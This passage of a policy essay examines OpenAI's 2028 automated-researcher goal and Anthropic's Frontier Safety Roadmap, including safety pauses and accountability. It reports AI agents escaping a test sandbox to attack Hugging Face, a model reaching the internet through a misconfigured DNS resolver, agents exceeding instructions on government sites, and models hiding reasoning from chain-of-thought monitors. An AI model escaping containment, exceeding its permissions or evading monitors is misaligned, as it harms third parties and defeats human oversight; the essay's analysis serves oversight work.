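OpenAI's weaker target may be better than its original one. Insisting that the company deliver the "fully automated" researcher it first described would mean asking for a more dangerous system. Some of the press still expects that system. In September, Cawley reported that a "fully automated AI researcher" was on schedule, and Kahn described one that could set its own research questions, a job Pachocki wants people to keep.

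### Why Altman preferred this goal to a date for AGI

During the livestream, a viewer asked when AGI would happen. Pachocki said he expected people to look back on these years as a transition, not a single moment when AGI arrived. Altman said the term had become "hugely overloaded". He thought it was more useful to aim for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means" than to look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone.

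This is a sensible reason, because people who disagree about whether a machine is generally intelligent might still agree about whether it had planned and finished a particular research project. But the advantage depends on the definition, and Altman did not provide one. He called the system "true" and "legitimate", words that are about as easy to argue over as "general". Willison's joke that RSI is OpenAI's new AGI suggests that the new terms could become as disputed as the old one.

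OpenAI could write a better definition of an automated researcher from data it already collects. In its November study of research acceleration, it looked at who had come up with the ideas behind its latest models. The definition could, for example, require that a system propose and test ideas without step-by-step help, and that its ideas account for a stated share of the improvements in a released model. Outsiders who thought the share too low would then have a specific figure to dispute.

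### OpenAI's doubts about its own goal

In the post that reported strong progress, OpenAI also said it had not yet worked out how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement (RSI) with aligned systems. It gave several reasons to automate research, including help with alignment and with defences against dangerous AI, but said these did not necessarily mean it should pursue rapid RSI. That decision would depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices.

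Pachocki went further in *An Alien Mind*, an essay he published the same day. He believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had a shared set of "safety bars", meaning standards they must meet before continuing.

Yet Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards RSI because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. OpenAI was even passing up improvements in mathematical research because it considered RSI and automated alignment research more urgent. He distinguished this from what the research community should do collectively, and did not claim that greatly accelerating AI research was the right choice for everyone. His position is consistent if labs face a collective action problem, where any lab that slowed down alone would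 fall behind, though all of them might prefer to slow down together. But it also means his hope for slowdowns depends on labs doing something he thinks would make them fall behind the frontier.

Kahn found a circular argument in the essay. Pachocki's strongest reason for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against other AI, so the answer to the dangers of powerful AI was to build more of it. The plan to use an automated researcher for alignment is similarly circular, and OpenAI had a similar plan in 2023, when it wanted to build an automated alignment researcher. The circularity is not necessarily a problem, because researchers could use a system they have good reason to trust to help align a slightly stronger one, then repeat the process. This works only if they can tell at each step whether the new system is trustworthy.

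Pachocki doubted that they would always be able to. OpenAI mainly checks by reading a model's chain of thought without training the model on it, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. He reported that this was becoming less reliable because models now put less of their reasoning into words, mix it with messages to people and other AIs that developers often have to supervise, and are better at manipulating it. He expected a lack of confidence in monitoring to hold back AI progress more and more. If he is right, OpenAI could have a capable enough automated researcher by March 2028 and still have no safe way to use it.

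### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

OpenAI has already had to choose between its schedule and safety. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

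On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its policy on dangerous capabilities. It moved work on the model to more secure environments, and many tasks had to wait until they met the new standard. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had resumed some training by then, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company admitted to "great cost and delays to frontier research".

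This was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The Philippine newspaper Inquirer quoted Altman telling reporters that the company had always promised to act if its models' capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, within a month of finding the evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities.

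OpenAI soon paused a second time, after a research model in training used a misconfigured DNS resolver (part of the system that looks up internet addresses) to get limited internet access on 20 September. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026). OpenAI had already moved to cut its training clusters off from the internet after the Hugging Face attack, but the model got around that barrier. The company now uses its strongest models to look for other ways out, and has built a central control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

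The reason for the second pause was less clear at the time. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported on 26 September that OpenAI had decided to pause training hours after disclosing a different problem, in which agents searching government websites had gone beyond their instructions. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again.

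These pauses are evidence that OpenAI will accept some delay for safety, but weaker evidence of what it would do if a pause put the 2028 goal at risk. Both came after a model had broken through a barrier, and OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume. Together they lasted 25 days, less than 3% of the time between the livestream and the end of March 2028, and they stopped only part of the company's research. OpenAI reaffirmed the March 2028 date less than three weeks after announcing the first pause.

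OpenAI also reported that the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59.2% in the week after the 7 August restrictions. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs. If there were 1,000 GPUs in use at first, Astra-class models would have dropped from about 255 to 104, while other models rose from 745 to 873. The total would have fallen by only about 2%, to 977.

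OpenAI concluded that its researchers had probably found other uses for the chips, and some of them had said so. This data covers one week of restrictions on one class of model, not the two-week pause, and some of the other work may have improved safety. But it shows how a company could pause its most dangerous model while its research as a whole hardly slowed. A pause meant to delay an automated researcher would have to cover the research that leads to one, whichever models that research uses. OpenAI wrote that discussions about the pace of AI should include how companies use computing power freed by new controls.

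### Whether a public date makes companies race

A public date might encourage racing because it gives rivals a deadline. With recursive self-improvement, being late could be a bigger disadvantage than usual. Suppose two labs are six months apart, and automated research doubles the speed of whichever lab has it. In the six months before the second lab reaches the same point, the first makes a year's worth of ordinary progress, so its lead doubles. A lab that believed OpenAI's date might therefore cut corners to avoid being second.

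There is plenty of evidence of competitive pressure. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a proposal for federal law, predicted that RSI would increase this pressure on companies and countries. Anthropic did not follow when OpenAI announced its first pause. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), although weeks earlier it had revealed that three of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. During the second pause, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there.

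None of this shows that the date made anyone go faster. Rivals could already see that OpenAI was trying to automate research, and they might have overestimated its progress if it had said nothing. OpenAI argued in its June proposal that a lack of shared measurements and transparency about recursive self-improvement could intensify competition. That argument supports publishing measurements more than publishing goals, since a company can announce a date however little progress it has made.

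The case for publishing the date is that it gives society time to prepare. The livestream gave 29 months' notice of something Altman thought could have extraordinary effects, and the notice reached some of its intended audience. A journalist at The Information singled out the "very specific prediction". A day after the livestream, an international monitor of AI incidents listed the plan as a potential future risk in the OECD's *OpenAI Plans Autonomous AI Researcher by 2028* (2025). An AI system wrote that entry, which does not represent the OECD's official view, so the entry is only weak evidence that the warning was heard.

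Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when one is needed. Governments would need years to create it, and would have little reason to hurry if every lab kept its plans secret. The date has probably done more good as a warning than harm by adding to the pressure to race, because most of that pressure comes from OpenAI and its rivals pursuing recursive self-improvement at all.

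The warning could still mislead people, because "by March 2028" sets only a latest date. A government that planned to have its safeguards ready in early 2028 would be unprepared if the automated researcher arrived in mid-2027. People who rely on a research goal usually lose out when the result is late, but here the greater danger is that it comes early. OpenAI's duty to warn under Scanlon's principles would therefore include telling people if it expected to succeed well ahead of schedule.

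### When a late result may be the responsible one

If OpenAI has no automated researcher in April 2028, it may have failed to build one or chosen to hold back. Under Bovens's account of accountability, the difference matters because a forum judges the actor's reasons as well as the outcome. If a monitoring system didn't work, for example, a regulator could commend OpenAI for missing the date to fix it, or condemn OpenAI for ignoring the fault to meet the date.

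A company whose research had stalled could also claim that it was delaying for safety, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it. They would need to know what OpenAI had found, when it found it, which work it stopped and what it did with the freed GPUs. It would help even more if OpenAI had said in advance what would make it wait.

The closest OpenAI has come to setting a safety condition on this goal is a statement by its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wrote that OpenAI should not pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement (RSI) "unless and until it can be done safely", and that safety bars should come first where they conflict with capability growth. But he did not set a bar or name anyone outside OpenAI to judge whether the company had met it. The condition also covers only fully autonomous RSI, and the March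 2028 goal is now for a supervised researcher, so OpenAI could reach the goal without the condition ever applying.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a more useful model. It covers three areas of dangerous capability. Once a system reaches the Critical level in any of them, the framework requires safeguards during development, not just before release. One of the areas is AI self-improvement, where fully automated AI research counts as Critical. The system Pachocki described in 2025 would therefore seem to need those safeguards, though he did not mention this when he announced the goal. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, so the requirement may change before such a system exists.

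OpenAI could attach a proper safety condition to its goal. It could aim to have a system capable of running three-month research projects by March 2028, but let the system run them only if outside evaluators had first tested the monitoring. The evaluators might have the system attempt to sabotage 300 experiments in ways its monitors did not know about. If the monitors caught every attempt, the evaluators could be 95% confident that the monitors would miss fewer than 1% of attempts like these, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. If the monitors failed, OpenAI would keep people approving each stage of a project, publish the result and set a new date. The restriction would apply to all of OpenAI's automated research, so that the company could not avoid it by moving the work to another model.

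The test could miss a system's sabotage if it took a form the evaluators had not thought of, and the numbers are only an illustration. But everyone would know beforehand which delays were legitimate, and OpenAI would have to answer for going ahead too soon as well as for being late.

### Requiring companies to track progress towards RSI

OpenAI's June proposal calls for a law on tracking RSI. It gives the central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. CAISI would urgently develop ways to measure progress towards RSI, and companies would share their measurements with it. Independent assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check the measurements and report back. Companies would face enforceable consequences for breaking the reporting and safety rules.

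The proposal is more limited than OpenAI's September summary of it as a requirement to track progress "publicly". Companies would have to publish reports describing how they track progress, with redactions for security and trade secrets, while the measurements and the assessors' findings would go to CAISI. The public might learn much less than it did from OpenAI's voluntary posts. OpenAI has promised to keep publishing information about its progress even without a law.

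CAISI would also have little power to act on what it learned. It could recommend safeguards before a model's release but could not block the release, as one commentator quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* pointed out. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's blueprint greatly exceeded expectations, though he cautioned that much depended on the details. By September, OpenAI's leaders were asking for more. Pachocki wanted mandatory safety bars for continued development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce, and Lehane wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop.

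A rival plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would give the government stronger powers. Companies would report on the automation of their research every quarter and whenever something important changed. If other measures failed to prevent a serious threat, the government could ask a court to halt a system's development or its use inside the company. The power over internal use matters because OpenAI could use an automated researcher for months without releasing it. But the reports would be confidential, so the public would have to trust the government to read them properly.

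Neither plan, as described, would make a company announce a target date or explain why it had changed one. Regulators would instead get regular measurements of how fast research automation was advancing, whether or not OpenAI kept mentioning its March 2028 goal.

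## Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap: dated goals with a public log

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a web page where Anthropic lists dated safety goals and records their outcomes. Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models, has required the company to keep a roadmap, update it and discuss any goals it misses. OpenAI and Amodei appear to have had no obligation to report back on the goals they announced. The roadmap started with eight goals. By December, Anthropic had declared four of them completed and retired a fifth, on alignment, that it had only partly met. The other three are due in 2027.

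The RSP revision that introduced the roadmap also dropped a pledge to pause AI development. People still disagree about whether the dated goals are a more realistic tool or a weak substitute for a promise.

### What version 3 of the policy changed

Anthropic published the original RSP in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections a model would need at each one. Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic would pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. They count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

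Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It still promised to delay its most capable models in some circumstances, such as when it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, but it no longer promised to hold back regardless of what its competitors did.

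The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it is going ahead with them. Anthropic must maintain the roadmap as well, with goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. The policy calls these goals "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and says Anthropic will "openly grade" its progress.

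The reporting is therefore the binding part. Anthropic must say whether it achieved its goals, set new goals when it achieves them, and cover changes and failures in its Risk Reports. It could miss every date and still comply, provided it said so. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the RSP, but the policy doesn't require board approval to change a goal on the roadmap.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

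Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3. Williams and Freund summarise one argument for it, that the old policy discouraged honesty about danger. Announcing that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky also argued that companies know too little about the future to choose binding commitments wisely.

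Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it dropped the pause pledge, but they came to support most of it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could honour the pledge and fall behind. It could keep the pledge but use an escape clause, which let it lower its protections if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. Or it could drop the pledge openly and offer something else. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the added transparency.

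Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep the pledge. But he argued that it had broken promises others had relied on, and that people should trust it less as a result. In his view, Anthropic now offers "no commitments, only statements of intent".

He had good evidence that people took the pledge seriously, because Anthropic's own staff had told them to. When a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, called the complaint lazy and quoted the policy's words "we commit to pause the scaling". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to the mast. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported version 3, conceded that the 2023 text and many of his colleagues' statements had made the commitments sound much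 more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement, on his own part as well as theirs.

Mowshowitz is therefore right about the past, even if Williams and Freund are right about what Anthropic should have done in 2026. The pledge came closer to meeting Scanlon's Principle F than most of the dated goals do. Some listeners badly wanted assurance that Anthropic would stop if its models became too dangerous, and Anthropic's employees knew this and gave them that assurance. The escape clause was a hedge, but hardly anyone who heard those employees would have thought it mattered much.

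Anthropic deserves credit for announcing the change before it faced a decision that the old pledge would have settled. But Thomas also wrote that staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3 from January 2025, which was 13 months before the public heard about it. Early discussion isn't a decision, and companies can't announce every idea they consider, but anyone who took a job at Anthropic in 2025 because of the pledge might reasonably wish they had known about it.

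CNN reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026), a step the pledge's defenders might not have expected. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost to itself. It is too early to tell whether this pause will qualify. It applies to general release, and Amodei wrote in his November essay that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

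The pause is also optional. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require it. Outsiders can now only ask Anthropic to stop, whereas under the 2023 pledge they could have said that it had to.

### The "forcing function" argument

Anthropic (2026) gives two reasons for publishing the roadmap's goals. It wants other developers, policymakers and customers to see where safety practices are heading. It also expects a public goal to act as a "forcing function". Many of the projects need people from departments that report to different managers, and a published goal helps get them all to prioritize the same work. The RSP adds that such work may require sacrifices and can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

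Anthropic's main evidence is its experience with ASL-3 protections, its term for a set of safeguards that includes filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons and measures against the theft of its models. The company believes the RSP helped it complete them. But the old RSP required a pause if the company failed, and the roadmap has no comparable consequence. The ASL-3 experience is therefore weak evidence that a date alone would have the same effect.

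The remaining incentive for Anthropic to meet its goals is to avoid embarrassment. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic said falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. Mowshowitz doubted that failing to meet a list of aspirations would look bad enough to provide the old incentives, but he thought such a list could substantially raise the chance of the work getting done.

A public goal puts no pressure on a company that can quietly weaken it. Anthropic therefore says that it may change the roadmap, but will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". This still lets it weaken a goal because it has changed its mind about what reduces risk, or because something else seems more urgent. The rule is also hard to check from outside because it depends on the company's reasons. If a team lacks the staff for two projects and drops one, its managers could truthfully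 say either that they set priorities or that they couldn't do both.

### What happened to the goals

The roadmap's log had 12 entries by 19 October 2026, some covering a single correction. The original wording of the goals is in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals the company has finished or significantly changed. The table combines the log and the archive, and lists each part of the security "moonshots" separately.

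| Goal | First date | Change | Outcome by 5 December 2026 | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin security moonshots | 1 April 2026 | None | Completed; logged 2 April | It had begun two projects |
| Moonshot: plan an extremely secure research environment (Phase 1) | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without matching physical controls | It put wider security improvements, and later "other work", first |
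| Moonshot: prototype of "provable inference" | 30 September 2026 | Renamed "inference verification" | "Broadly achieved" and "in full" | The old name suggested too narrow an approach |
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Completed 29 March; no new goal | Other internal processes would provide enough pressure |
| Roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None | Declared complete 8 July; two new policy goals in October | Its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the goal |
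| Uphold Claude's Constitution (alignment) | 1 October 2026 | Deadline for publishing updates loosened in July | Partly unmet; retired 19 October | It wants to reflect on which alignment goals work best |
| Automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed 6 October 2026 | It matched or beat the best human entry in 24 of 24 comparisons |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | |
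| "Eyes on everything" monitoring of AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | |
| Wider security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added in October | Open | It is building more of its own data centres |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | New in October | Open | |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI | 15 January 2027 | New in October | Open | |

The log makes it much harder for a goal to lapse as OpenAI's Superalignment goal did, because anyone can look up when Anthropic moved or retired a goal and what reason it gave. Anthropic also published its confidence in many of the goals when it set them. For example, it was "highly confident" of finishing the data-retention report but only moderately confident about the red-teaming. Readers could tell a stretch target from a near certainty, which they could not do with Altman's remarks about the intern.

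Anthropic didn't say exactly when it met two of the goals it logged as complete. It logged the moonshot launch a day after the target date and the roadmap for policymakers a week after, so either could have been slightly late. Few people would mind if the policymaker roadmap was a few days late, but a log of dated goals should include completion dates.

### The security moonshots

The moonshots were attempts to protect Anthropic from the world's best-resourced attackers. One was to build a small imitation of the company's main workflows under extreme security, to find out how much slower the work would become. It was to include networks cut off from the outside world and "commensurate physical security controls". Phase 1 was only an inventory of the necessary components, with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

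On 5 May, ten days before Phase 1 was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months. It said it wanted to use the people and money for its wider programme of security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

This delay probably complies with Anthropic's rule, because the company postponed one safety goal to speed up another and did not drop the postponed goal. Its reason is also plausible, since fixing many ordinary weaknesses may well protect a company better than designing an ideal system it cannot yet use. However, only Anthropic knows whether Phase 1 was on schedule when it made the decision.

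In the May version of the page, Anthropic (2026) gave the goal's date as 15 September in the heading but 30 September in the log. In July it changed the heading to 30 September and said the earlier date was a typing error. Without the log, this correction would have looked like a second delay.

In October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had built prototype environments and run work in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had also made the inventory and begun putting the listed controls into production. But it had not focused on matching physical controls, because it favoured other work.

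Anthropic's grade is fair for Phase 1 but generous for the whole project. Under the original goal, Phase 1 required only the inventory and the analysis, and Anthropic also built prototypes. The project as a whole was supposed to include physical controls, which Anthropic didn't deliver. Despite its doubts in May, the company now plans to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

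The other moonshot was a way to prove which model produced an output. Attackers who broke into Anthropic might alter a model after training, and a reliable signature on each output would help expose them. Anthropic reported a working prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. While developing it, the company began signing all the text its models produce internally, and has already caught one rare, harmless glitch this way.

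Anthropic originally described the technique as "reliably, provably" signing outputs. When it graded the goal, it dropped "provable" from the name because its real aim was high confidence that nobody had tampered with the outputs, and there are several ways to get that. The new name may be more accurate, but it also sets a lower standard than proof. Anthropic has not explained how hard the prototype would be to fool, so outsiders can't tell whether the old name would have fit.

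### Data retention and the policy roadmap

Many of Anthropic's customers have agreements under which the company keeps none of their data. This protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic set a goal of writing an internal report on the problem by 1 April, and finished it three days early.

The archive shows that Anthropic had described the next step in two slightly different ways. In its summary of the goal, it wrote that it would complete the analysis "and set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals based on it". In the details, it promised only that within six weeks it would either publish a new goal or announce that it would not. On 5 May it announced that it would not publish one, which was consistent with the details but less than the summary had led readers to expect.

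The reason Anthropic gave was that a major project on data retention was already under way and that other internal processes would move it along well enough without a public date. That may be true, but it complicates the forcing-function argument, because it suggests that the company can sometimes do without a public date when the work matters. With a public goal, customers and regulators would still have known what to expect and when. Instead, Anthropic has promised to publish its thinking, without giving a date.

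The policy goal was to share ambitious proposals for managing the risks of AI across the industry. Anthropic had described a "regulatory ladder", in which the rules become stricter as models become more dangerous. The highest rungs would be closer to the regulation of nuclear energy or finance than to that of software. Anthropic decided in July that its Advanced AI Framework met this goal. A goal to publish something is easy to verify, though "ambitious" is a matter of opinion. In October, Anthropic replaced the goal with two narrower policy goals.

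### Automated red-teaming

Anthropic uses separate AI systems, called classifiers, to block dangerous requests and answers. It also runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and hundreds of people have taken part. Its goal was to build an internal method of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) that was at least as good as all of them together at getting past the classifiers. It decided in advance to test this by writing a report judging whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's.

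Anthropic declared success nearly three months early. It had tested an automated system on eight questions from bounties that ran between April and September, using three generations of classifier, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

These results are impressive, but the 24 comparisons provide less information than 24 independent ones would, because a system that wins on a question against one classifier will often win on the same question against the next version. The Wilson formula would put the system's true rate of matching or beating the best person between 86% and 100% if all 24 were independent, but between 68% and 100% if only the eight questions count as independent.

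Beating the best entry is also different from matching everyone's collective ability. Hundreds of people may find many different jailbreaks for one question, and a system could find the best one each time but miss several others that a defender would want to know about. The original goal also covered both chemical and biological weapons, while the comparison Anthropic described used only its biological weapons classifiers. The company has promised a longer post about the work, which could settle these points if it includes how many distinct jailbreaks each side found.

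Even so, this goal comes closest to being a good dated research goal. Anthropic published its date, measure, point of comparison and level of confidence beforehand. It could have made the result more convincing by asking an outsider to write the report.

### The retired alignment goal

Claude's Constitution describes what kind of entity Anthropic wants its model to be and which principles the model should follow. The alignment goal, due on 1 October 2026, set out how the company would check that it lived up to this document. Anthropic promised to keep the public text up to date, check a representative sample of its training data against it, and assess each major model's behaviour with both interpretability and other methods. It would also "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models were aligned, probably by testing whether its assessments could detect models that it had deliberately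 misaligned.

Anthropic changed the goal once before the deadline. The goal originally required it to publish updates to the Constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July, Anthropic changed this to within 90 days of the internal or external deployment of a model trained on the new text. If it rewrote the document on 1 March and first deployed a model trained on it on 1 June, the old wording would require publication by 30 May and the new wording by 30 August.

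Anthropic called this a clarification, but it also loosened the deadline. There is a reasonable case for the change, because people mostly need to know which principles the models in use have learned, and a draft that never reaches a model affects nobody. Nothing suggests that Anthropic made it because it couldn't publish in time.

On 19 October, 18 days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the goal and reported mixed results:

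- It had kept the Constitution public and up to date, and its automated assessments measured how well models followed it.
- It had run the check on training data at first, but stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A recent repeat also found nothing.
- It had tested its alignment arguments with deliberately misaligned models, though "not as extensively as we had intended".
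- It had made interpretability an important part of its assessments and included evidence from it in all recent system cards, as it calls its model cards.

The interpretability part had a stricter test than this. Anthropic had aimed for interpretability to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", meaning it should reveal something that watching and questioning the model did not. A system card can include plenty of interpretability evidence that only confirms what testers already knew. Natural language autoencoders have revealed unspoken awareness of being tested, so Anthropic had at least some basis for arguing that it had passed, but it did not make that argument in its log entry. This was a missed opportunity, because the test was more modest than Amodei's 2027 goal and would have been a useful step towards it.

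The archive also shows that Anthropic's admitted shortfall was, surprisingly, in red-teaming. Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence in the interpretability work, because new techniques might not be ready when a model was, but "high confidence" in the rest of the alignment assessments, including red-teaming. It did warn that it had done only a few limited exercises and would need more to call the work thorough. Eight months later, it had still done less than it intended, and it gave no reason.

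Dropping the routine data check fits Anthropic's rule, since the company's reason was that the check seemed useless. One might still disagree with the method, because finding nothing is limited reassurance when the check looked only for serious inconsistencies that Claude could detect.

Retiring the whole goal is harder to reconcile with the rule. Anthropic said it wanted to spend more time considering which goals were most effective for alignment, which would be a legitimate reason if it were the only one. But it gave this reason after the deadline, while admitting it had not finished. It could have moved the date for the red-teaming and retired the rest. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic thought more red-teaming wasn't worth doing or had failed to get it done, and the rule is meant to prevent only the latter.

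The roadmap now has no dated alignment goal, although alignment is one of the four areas the RSP requires it to cover. Anthropic still promises to publish new versions of the Constitution within the 90 days. It says it will publish more of its thinking about alignment goals, but gives no date.

This gap may soon matter. On the same page, Anthropic writes that AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and that it expects to be consistently running systematic alignment audits by then. The RSP also lists alignment assessments, with meaningful use of interpretability and red-teaming, among its plans for that stage. According to a footnote, the list only summarises commitments made elsewhere, and the goal that described the alignment assessments in most detail no longer appears.

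### Who can check the grades

Anthropic chooses its goals, judges whether it has met them and decides how much to publish. Williams and Freund describe this as "grading its own homework". Anthropic has reported unfavourable facts that outsiders would probably not have discovered, such as the missing physical controls and the unfinished red-teaming. But it has not plainly described any goal in the log as "missed", even the alignment goal.

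The public version of the roadmap leaves out some material that Anthropic says would expose valuable research or help attackers. Withholding a list of security weaknesses is reasonable, but it makes the goals harder to judge. For example, Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of its planned security improvements by July 2027. Only someone with the full list could tell whether Anthropic had completed 60% or 90% of them, or had left the most important ones until last.

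All full-time employees see the unredacted roadmap, as do the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. This access matters most for the roadmap's role as a forcing function, because a busy manager may find it easy to ignore a long safety document on a public website, but a colleague who knows the date can ask about it in a meeting. Sharing the full roadmap internally also makes it riskier for Anthropic to mislead the public, because many people would know.

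However, employees are a poor substitute for an independent judge, because their careers depend on the company and they may not be free to discuss the redacted parts. They can anonymously report breaches of the RSP, which would include hiding a missed goal but not missing one, since the goals are not commitments. The board and the trust come closer to a forum in Bovens's sense, since they receive the information and can ask questions. Whether they have asked any about the roadmap is not public.

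Anthropic has given the trust a little more power since version 3.0. The trust can now request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. Because Risk Reports have to cover roadmap changes and missed goals, the trust could have an outsider examine the retired alignment goal, though Anthropic could keep the review private. The RSP also provides for a roughly yearly outside check on whether the company followed its main procedures. This check excludes "substantive outcomes", so it could confirm that Anthropic reported on its red-teaming but not assess the quality of that work.

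Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have formally reviewed the roadmap, and commentators differ on it. Williams and Freund thought its near-term goals made it easier to judge whether the company's plans were realistic, but suggested that Anthropic could also have committed a minimum level of staff or money to the goals. Chris Painter of METR liked the idea of safety roadmaps that the public could verify, but feared that without firm thresholds, danger might rise slowly without ever triggering an alarm. In a follow-up post on version 3, Mowshowitz found some good details in the roadmap, but called the policy as a whole "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

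Outside reviewers could scrutinize the roadmap as METR did the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how much employees gained from using the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. A reviewer of the roadmap with similar access might question what Anthropic means by "broadly achieved".

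Regular disclosure can also win over sceptics. By August, Mowshowitz had written in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong to doubt the Risk Reports, because Anthropic was revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose, provided it was not leaving out the worst. An Anthropic spokesperson had told CNN in February that the new policy was the company's strongest yet on "public accountability and transparency", as KRDO reported. The reports and the log support the claim about transparency. Accountability would also require somebody who can demand better answers, and the old pledge, despite its loopholes, gave critics a stronger basis for such demands.

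Anthropic should cover the October changes in its next Risk Report, due by February 2027, because they came after the August report. It could explain there why the red-teaming fell short and whether interpretability passed its original test.

### The goals due next

Four more goals fall due in the six weeks after 5 December 2026. The earliest, due on 15 December, is a proposal on how governments can support embedded evaluators like the outside experts now working with Anthropic. Anthropic does not appear to have published it yet. The company made a start in November, when Amodei included embedded evaluators among his five principles for AI legislation, but the goal requires more detail, including who would pay the evaluators, what access they would need and how to protect their independence.

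Two safeguards are due on 1 January 2027. One is a system that can investigate attempts to misuse Claude with little or no human help, beginning with possible cyberattacks on some of Anthropic's products. The other would bring together records of all critical AI development at the company and use AI to search them for problems, including misconduct by employees or AI systems. Anthropic describes the second goal as "moving toward" monitoring everything, and almost any progress could count as that. Anthropic set no numerical test for either goal, so its grading will show whether it holds itself to the original wording.

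Unusually, the goal for 15 January commits Anthropic to either publishing a proposed framework for controlling the pace of AI development or explaining why it decided not to. It can miss the goal only by doing neither, which makes this a weak research target but a fairly good promise that Anthropic will explain its decisions. If the alignment goal had included the same condition, Anthropic would have had to publicly explain the unfinished red-teaming by 1 October.

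## Two dates to check from outside: OpenAI's opt-out tool and Isomorphic Labs' first drug trials

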